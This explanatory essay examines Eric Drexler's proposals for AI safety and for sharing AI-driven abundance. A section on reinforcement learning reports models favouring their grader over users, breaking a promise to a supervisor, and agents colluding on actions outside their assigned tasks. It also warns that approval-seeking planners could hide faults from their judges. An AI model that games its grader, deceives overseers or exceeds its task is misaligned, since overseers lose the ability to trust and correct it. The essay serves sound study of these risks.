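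By 2023 Drexler had worked out a more definite proposal for keeping people in charge, which he calls an open agency. People give a goal to several generative models, which produce different plans. Other models criticise and compare the plans to help people choose. Task-focused agents then carry out the chosen plan in small steps, with budgets and schedules, while separate systems monitor the results and prompt revisions. He intends this for large projects such as building a factory or developing a drug. For driving a car, he thinks a single agent may be efficient and safe.

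Drexler states that one very capable model could fill any or all of the roles in an open agency. The approach therefore avoids the objection that damaged his earlier expectation of specialised systems for specialised services. But a critic may share the proposer's blind spots if both are copies of the same model. Drexler also writes that dangerous agents could still emerge, with or without human direction, and that preventing catastrophe may require a degree of human coordination that is hard to achieve.

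Drexler makes his fullest case against expecting AI systems to have goals of their own in a newsletter essay, *Why AI Systems Don't Want Anything* (2025). He begins by comparing what evolution and machine learning select. Evolution selected whole organisms, and those that failed to preserve themselves left no descendants. Machine learning selects parameters that reduce error on training tasks, and the system's own survival is not part of that objective. He argues that this produces "responsive agency" by default, in which a system applies its intelligence when someone gives it a task or a role. He compares AI to domestic animals, which people bred for usefulness at the expense of fitness in the wild.

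The essay is more cautious than its title. Drexler accepts that language models learn patterns of self-preservation and ambition from human writing and can reproduce them when the context prompts them. In a note he lists other routes to goal-directed behaviour, including reinforcement learning, economic pressure and designs that maintain goals over time. He calls the result "contingent agency" because it depends on conditions that developers and governments can change. The distinction helps in choosing a remedy, but it does not reduce the danger. Training on long tasks could also favour self-preservation without anyone intending it, since a system that stops running cannot finish its work.

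Drexler says less about why people would want agents. Owen Cotton-Barratt has read Drexler for more than a decade and admires his work. In *How and why to read Drexler on AI*, the first topic he lists as missing is what happens in circumstances where people would want agents even though powerful alternatives exist. In Drexler's own 2023 review of CAIS, he conceded that the development of general agents seemed likely. A commenter on the review suggested one reason to want them, which is that the owner of an agent that could earn money in any way it found, with little supervision, would value it highly whether or not the economy needed it.

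### Evidence from reinforcement learning

In his report, Drexler argues that reinforcement learning systems are not equivalent to reward-seeking agents. Rewards, in his account, are signals that adjust parameters during training, and a trained system need not seek them. But in London he warned of "nasty scenarios" if someone gave a money-maximising learner unchecked access to the internet.

*Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026), a study from OpenAI and the evaluation group Apollo Research, tested something close to this. It examined whether a model's behaviour depends on its beliefs about what is rewarded by its grader, the automated process that scores its output. The researchers took four versions of OpenAI's o3 from different stages of one reinforcement learning run, which aimed at capability and included no safety training.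 They trained copies of each version on invented documents. One copy learned that the grader preferred a certain coding style, f, and users preferred the opposite, while another copy learned the reverse. If R is how often a copy uses style f, the measure is R(grader wants f, users want the opposite) − R(grader wants the opposite, users want f). A positive number means that the model favours the style it believes the grader wants.

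On average across fourteen coding evaluations, later versions sided more with the grader, while their choices in conflicts that did not involve the grader changed comparatively little. The full paper, *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, also reports an honesty test in which the model had to promise a supervisor not to use a tool it needed for its task. A late version broke the promise 87% of the time when it had learned that the grader rewarded finished tasks and OpenAI's leaders wanted honesty, but 9% of the time when it had learned the reverse. An early version broke it 40% and 24% of the time, respectively.

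The rise was smaller and the evidence mixed on two of the four main coding evaluations. Most of the tasks were short programming exercises, and the o3 versions had not gone through the safety training that precedes a public release. But when Højmark and colleagues checked their method on models trained to please a known party, it identified the right party each time on short Python tasks. They also cite Anthropic's tests of a newer model, Claude Fable 5, in which unspoken reasoning about graders grew during training.

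Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) found that agents in an OpenAI evaluation had worked together on actions they recognised as outside their assigned tasks. They reported this in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, written for METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models.

The findings count against the claim that training on tasks yields systems that stay within them, but they don't refute the claim that bounded tasks are possible. The programming exercises were bounded, and a translator can still do nothing except translate. Drexler can still say that rewards are only parameter updates, but a model can learn from those updates to pursue the grader's approval, which is enough to cause this failure. In one published example, the late o3 version broke its promise even though it had recalled that OpenAI's leaders treated broken promises as a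 serious failure, so a predictive model of human concerns would not have given it any new information.

Open agency doesn't avoid the problem by itself. The critics and human decision makers in an open agency judge the proposers' work, much as graders do in training. A proposer that has learned to seek approval will tend to write plans that look good to those judging it, including plans whose faults they are unlikely to notice.

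## Misuse, conflict and sharing the gains

An AI service that stays within its task can still do great harm if someone gives it a harmful task. Drexler did not tell audiences that AI services would be safe by default, and most of the dangers he described in London in 2018 came from people's actions.

### Companies, states and instability

A listener asked whether people could trust technology giants such as Facebook and Google to get alignment right. Drexler answered "Google more than Facebook" and gave no reason. He worried less about whether organisations would build aligned AI than about whether the organisations themselves were aligned with general goals. He expected human decision makers to exploit AI's planning skills sooner than a high-level AI system would, because people would understand the strategic setting first. For instance, they know that intelligence agencies may be watching,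 which he thought would be very hard for a reinforcement learner to learn. This contrast was weak even in 2018, because he pointed out in the same session that machines can learn from reading, and language models are trained on a great deal of text about surveillance.

Another listener asked whether a state could take over the world using only AI services. Drexler said "Maybe so" but called the attempt very risky while other states had comparable technology. He said that much greater productive capacity and benign, effective security systems might reduce the temptation, but he did not explain what would stop a state with a clear lead.

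When asked to name the greatest AI threat of the next 10 to 20 years, Drexler said instability. Some of it would be "organic", meaning unintended. As AI spreads, it changes economic relationships and how information flows among people, which could cause conflict and weaken political institutions. He also imagined good or bad actors using AI-written propaganda to move elections "in crazy directions". He asked what could counter bad actors who used such systems, but did not offer an answer. An arms race between states could lead to war, including nuclear war. Someone might also release a capable hacking system that cripples the computers everyone depends on, whether or not the damage serves that person's aims.

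He gave no probabilities for these dangers and did not rank them. The hacking scenario begins when a human decides to release the system, but that decision may not be necessary, since the agents METR investigated knowingly went beyond their assigned tasks.

Drexler said that people thinking about the longer term should assume humanity has already solved the earlier problems, since otherwise there would be little to plan for. The solutions would probably include ways to stabilise competition and a form of surveillance that people find attractive. The remaining questions would be whether people should upload their minds, how to treat AI systems that are the moral equivalent of people, and what to do with the cosmos. Most of the political difficulty therefore comes in the earlier period, which his second London talk covered.

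### A thousand times more to share

A change is Pareto-preferred if it makes at least one party better off and nobody worse off. In *Paretotopian Goal Alignment* (2018), Drexler asked for something stronger, a range of futures in which nearly everyone gains a great deal. He called this range Paretotopia.

He began with two parties dividing a fixed quantity of resources. AI-driven automation would then greatly enlarge the total. He assumed that the value of resources grows with their logarithm, so that each doubling is worth the same. Drexler (2024), in an essay also titled *Paretotopian Goal Alignment*, gives the example that a rise from $100,000 to $200,000 is worth as much as a rise from $100 million to $200 million. When the total is vast, a party with a reasonable share already has most of the benefit it could get. Trying to take nearly everything adds little and provokes resistance,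 or as he said in London, "greed brings risk". He concluded that each party does best by aiming for an outcome that looks reasonably fair to the others.

This example takes its growth figures and the 90% share from the talk, while the equal start and the result of a failed grab are assumptions added here. Two parties start with 0.5 each. They can split the enlarged total equally, or one can try to grab 90% of it. If the grab fails, that party keeps its original 0.5. If E is the gain from an equal split and G the gain from a successful grab, grabbing has the higher expected gain only when its chance of success exceeds E/G.

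| Total after growth | Gain from an equal split | Gain from taking 90% | Left for the other party | Chance of success needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | ln 1.5 = 0.41 | ln 2.7 = 0.99 | 0.15 | 41% |
| 1,000 | ln 1,000 = 6.91 | ln 1,800 = 7.50 | 100 | 92% |

With 50% growth, the victim of a grab ends up with less than a third of what it had, but with thousandfold growth it is still 200 times richer than before.

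On a logarithmic scale, the extra gain from taking 90% instead of half is ln 1.8, or 0.59, in both rows. Growth therefore changes the decision only by raising what the grabber could lose. The size of that loss depends on what happens after a failed grab. If the loser still receives 10% of the total, grabbing is worthwhile above a 73% chance of success, with or without the thousandfold growth. Drexler's conclusion holds if conflict would destroy the expansion itself, as a nuclear war might. It is much weaker for a company that tries to corner a market and, if it fails, keeps a smaller share of a booming economy.

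Drexler recognised part of this difficulty in a note to the 2024 essay. He wrote that most people would care far more about doubling their present income than about doubling a windfall of $100 million, although the two are equal on a logarithmic scale. He concluded that the value of an outcome depends on a person's situation when choosing. That is plausible, but the argument then relies on a psychological claim instead of the logarithmic formula.

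He added that decision makers must face the expansion as a single choice. At the 3.5% annual growth he cites as typical of the world economy, a 50% increase takes about 12 years and a thousandfold increase about 200. A thousandfold increase is also roughly seventeen successive increases of 50%, and if the parties contest each one separately, the 41% threshold applies every time.

The model also assumes that both parties can fight back. The risk of conflict protects China from the United States, but it does little for a poor farmer with nothing to withhold. The farmer depends on someone deciding to give, which abundance makes easier. Giving away 1% of one's resources is a loss of only 0.01 on the logarithmic scale, however large the fortune.

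### Rank and power

Some goods stay scarce no matter how much an economy produces. *Evolutionary Considerations Against a Plastic Utopia* (2025), a blog post about Nick Bostrom's book *Deep Utopia*, gives the example of first place in a contest. If people value wealth mainly as a way to outrank others, increasing total wealth won't satisfy them.

Drexler proposed leaving the ranking of wealth as it is. Billionaires would remain on top and build starships, while the poor would have "only" orbital spacecraft, and he told the audience that he was serious. In his answer to a question about diversity in AI, he said that he wanted to avoid serious opposition, and that billionaires might oppose the whole plan if they lost their relative position. He also wanted a joint process to represent the interests of many groups, because nobody can fully understand those groups from a distance.

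This reply should reassure people who are already at the top more than a rising power that wants to overtake its rival. Suppose each party in the example also values the ratio of its holdings to the other's, on the same logarithmic scale and with equal weight. Taking 90% then adds ln 9, or 2.20, to the value of success, which lowers the chance of success needed in the thousandfold case from 92% to 71%.

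Drexler's later writing concedes more about the limits of abundance. In 2024 he wrote that great wealth can soften rivalry over status "to some degree", but that the value people place on power over others "remains problematic". *Coercive Cooperation* (2025) acknowledges in a note that his figures, which count material welfare, may undervalue "the joys of crushing an adversary" or of recovering sacred national soil. These concessions apply to his earlier claim, made in London, that fighting over resources in the South China Sea would look absurd to people expecting great abundance. The claim holds for fish and gas, but part of the dispute is over sovereignty and military position, which greater production can't provide to every claimant.

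### Defences and promises

Even a state that wants nothing from its neighbours may fear what they will do with a thousand times more resources. Political scientists call one form of this problem the security dilemma, in which weapons that one side buys for defence look aggressive to the other, which arms in turn. Drexler told the London audience that truly defensive systems would offer an "exit door" from such a race. He mentioned structured transparency, arrangements that reveal agreed information while protecting other secrets, but did not explain it there. *Framework for a Hypercapable World* lists some of the tools, including automatic redaction, time-limited access and permissions that need several parties' consent. In the same essay he says that abundance addresses the motive for conflict but not security.

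Drexler set out the strategic problem in *Coercive Cooperation*. Each of two great powers can cooperate on defence or seek domination. If both cooperate, each gets 95. If only one seeks domination, it gets 100 and the other loses 100. If both seek it, each faces an uncertain result between those extremes. He wrote that informed, rational states with confidence in each other would choose cooperation. His numbers do not quite support this, because a state that is sure its rival will cooperate still does better by seeking domination (100 rather than 95). It also does better by seeking domination if its rival does, since an uncertain result is better than a certain loss of 100. This is the prisoner's dilemma, in which each side's best reply leaves both worse off.

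Working defences would change the result. If the attacker loses 100 when an attempt at domination fails, the attempt beats cooperation only when its chance of success exceeds 97.5%. Defences could therefore deter an attack even if they were far from perfect, provided the attacker knows they exist and believes they work. The defending state needs more than this, because its survival would depend on them.

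Drexler bases his case that such defences are possible on what he calls a truism, that advanced AI resources, "properly positioned, can thwart anything". He suggests that AI could monitor gene synthesis everywhere and stop anyone from making a pandemic organism. He acknowledges that intervention on this scale "immediately suggests dystopian prospects". Positioning these systems properly is also most of the difficulty, since states would have to agree on who positions and controls them.

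Drexler relies on the political scientist Robert Jervis, who argued that the security dilemma eases when defence has the advantage and states can tell defensive weapons from offensive ones. Drexler expects AI to bring about both conditions. He also expects the transition to be affordable because arms makers could turn the technology of the arms race to defensive use. But if that conversion is easy, a state might convert its systems back, and its rivals would find it harder to tell whether those systems were defensive or offensive.

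Drexler names three obstacles: distrust, ignorance of what defence could achieve, and institutions organised around winning. He proposes pressing a rival to accept an arrangement that benefits both sides. He prefers describing what will follow from the situation, which the strategist Thomas Schelling called a warning, to threatening punishment. He writes that a rival that understands mutual security and still refuses it signals possible hostile intent. But the rival might also refuse because it doubts the inspections, and a military build-up in response would confirm its fears.

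### The Foresight salon

Drexler's plan needs a world where many actors keep enough power to bargain. All three speakers at the Foresight salon preferred such a world, though they came to that view from different kinds of work. Foresight Institute's *Your invite to Decentralized Approaches to AI* connects Drexler with CAIS and presents Mark S. Miller as a pioneer of smart contracts, agreements that software carries out. Robin Hanson had worked on prediction markets since 1988 and proposed "futarchy", a form of government that uses them to choose policies.

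The organisers hoped to find out how these ideas might shape mainstream thinking about AI. In its report on the evening, Foresight Institute thanks the audience for taking part but doesn't include their questions or Allison Duettmann's.

Other work by the speakers bears on Drexler's approach. According to the description of Miller's podcast episode *Civilization as relevant superintelligence*, people already have experience aligning organisations with their goals, even if nobody knows how to align an artificial general intelligence. Foresight Institute's *Welcome New Players*, a chapter from a book by Miller, Christine Peterson and Duettmann, treats civilisation as a superintelligence that already serves human interests. Miller's contracts could help with promises to share, because software can release a payment without anyone having to trust the payer, but they cannot make a government give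 up a missile.

*Multipolar AI is Underrated*, an online essay that names CAIS among its starting points, argues that a world with many powers and no single ruler might be the lesser evil but would still need ways to reduce its own risks.

Hanson disagreed with much of the field about when to work on reducing the risk from advanced AI. In an interview with the research group AI Impacts, he said that now was probably not the right time, whereas Drexler's political strategy depends on doing the work early.

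### Policies prepared before anyone wants them

People may hold back for the sake of future abundance only if they expect it. In the worked example, a party that expects thousandfold growth needs a 92% chance of success before it will attempt a grab, while a party that expects 50% growth needs only 41%. A sceptical government could therefore start a conflict that a more hopeful one wants to avoid.

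In 2018, Drexler thought the main obstacle was what officials would believe. He complained that there was no overlap between the technologies they found credible and those that were realistic given physics and engineering. He proposed starting with milder possibilities that called for similar policies and that officials could already discuss without embarrassment.

| What Drexler considered realistic | What people could already discuss |
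|---|---|
| Superintelligent AI services | Wide use of advanced AI |
| Production limited only by physics | Large-scale automation, already a worry because of jobs |
| Solar-system-scale energy, about 10²⁶ watts | Very cheap solar power, with carbon capture |
| Resources from across the solar system | More efficient use of resources, perhaps asteroid mining |
| Complete defensive stability | Greater defensive stability |

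Official policy, which Drexler called "track one", would carry on as usual. On "track two", people outside that process would draft agreements and contingency plans acceptable to groups as different as the US military, the Chinese Communist Party, billionaires and the rural poor. Officials could humour them without giving up much. Eventually "a hard shove from reality" would discredit the usual policies, and leaders looking for something else would find a worked-out alternative that many institutions already knew about. In *Framework for a Hypercapable World* he adds that the planners can begin without consensus or their leaders' approval.

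The method is sensible because planning takes few resources compared with a war. It also doesn't require officials to accept Drexler's boldest forecasts, which some readers distrust. In the discussion under *How and why to read Drexler on AI*, one commenter called his record of long-term prediction extremely poor. Another replied that Drexler had foreseen in 1986 a global hypertext system within a decade, that he has almost entirely stopped predicting dates, and that people should read him to imagine what is possible.

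Drexler took the theme of abundance to a wider audience in a 2022 episode of *Utility + Function* subtitled "Envisioning Abundance Through Artificial Worlds" (DRSS, *K. Eric Drexler*, 2022). The episode's description connects his work on AI with his earlier effort to explain nanotechnology to the public. The simulated environments in his software project could make abundance easier to believe in, though the description does not mention dividing the gains.

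The greatest weakness of the strategy is its timing. Drexler (2024), in *AI-Driven Strategic Transformation*, accepts that states will go on competing in the near term and proposes that they switch to cooperation late. Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues (2024), in *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics*, give a reason to doubt that cooperation can wait. Drawing on 43 sessions of Intelligence Rising, an exercise in which players act out possible AI futures, they report that races destabilised the simulated world and that international cooperation was crucial to reducing catastrophic risk. Players also found it hard to reconcile corporate with national interests, a conflict that a model with two unified parties leaves out. Players in a simulation risk nothing, so real governments may be more careful. But a plan to cooperate late requires rivals to get through the race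 with enough trust left to inspect each other's defences.
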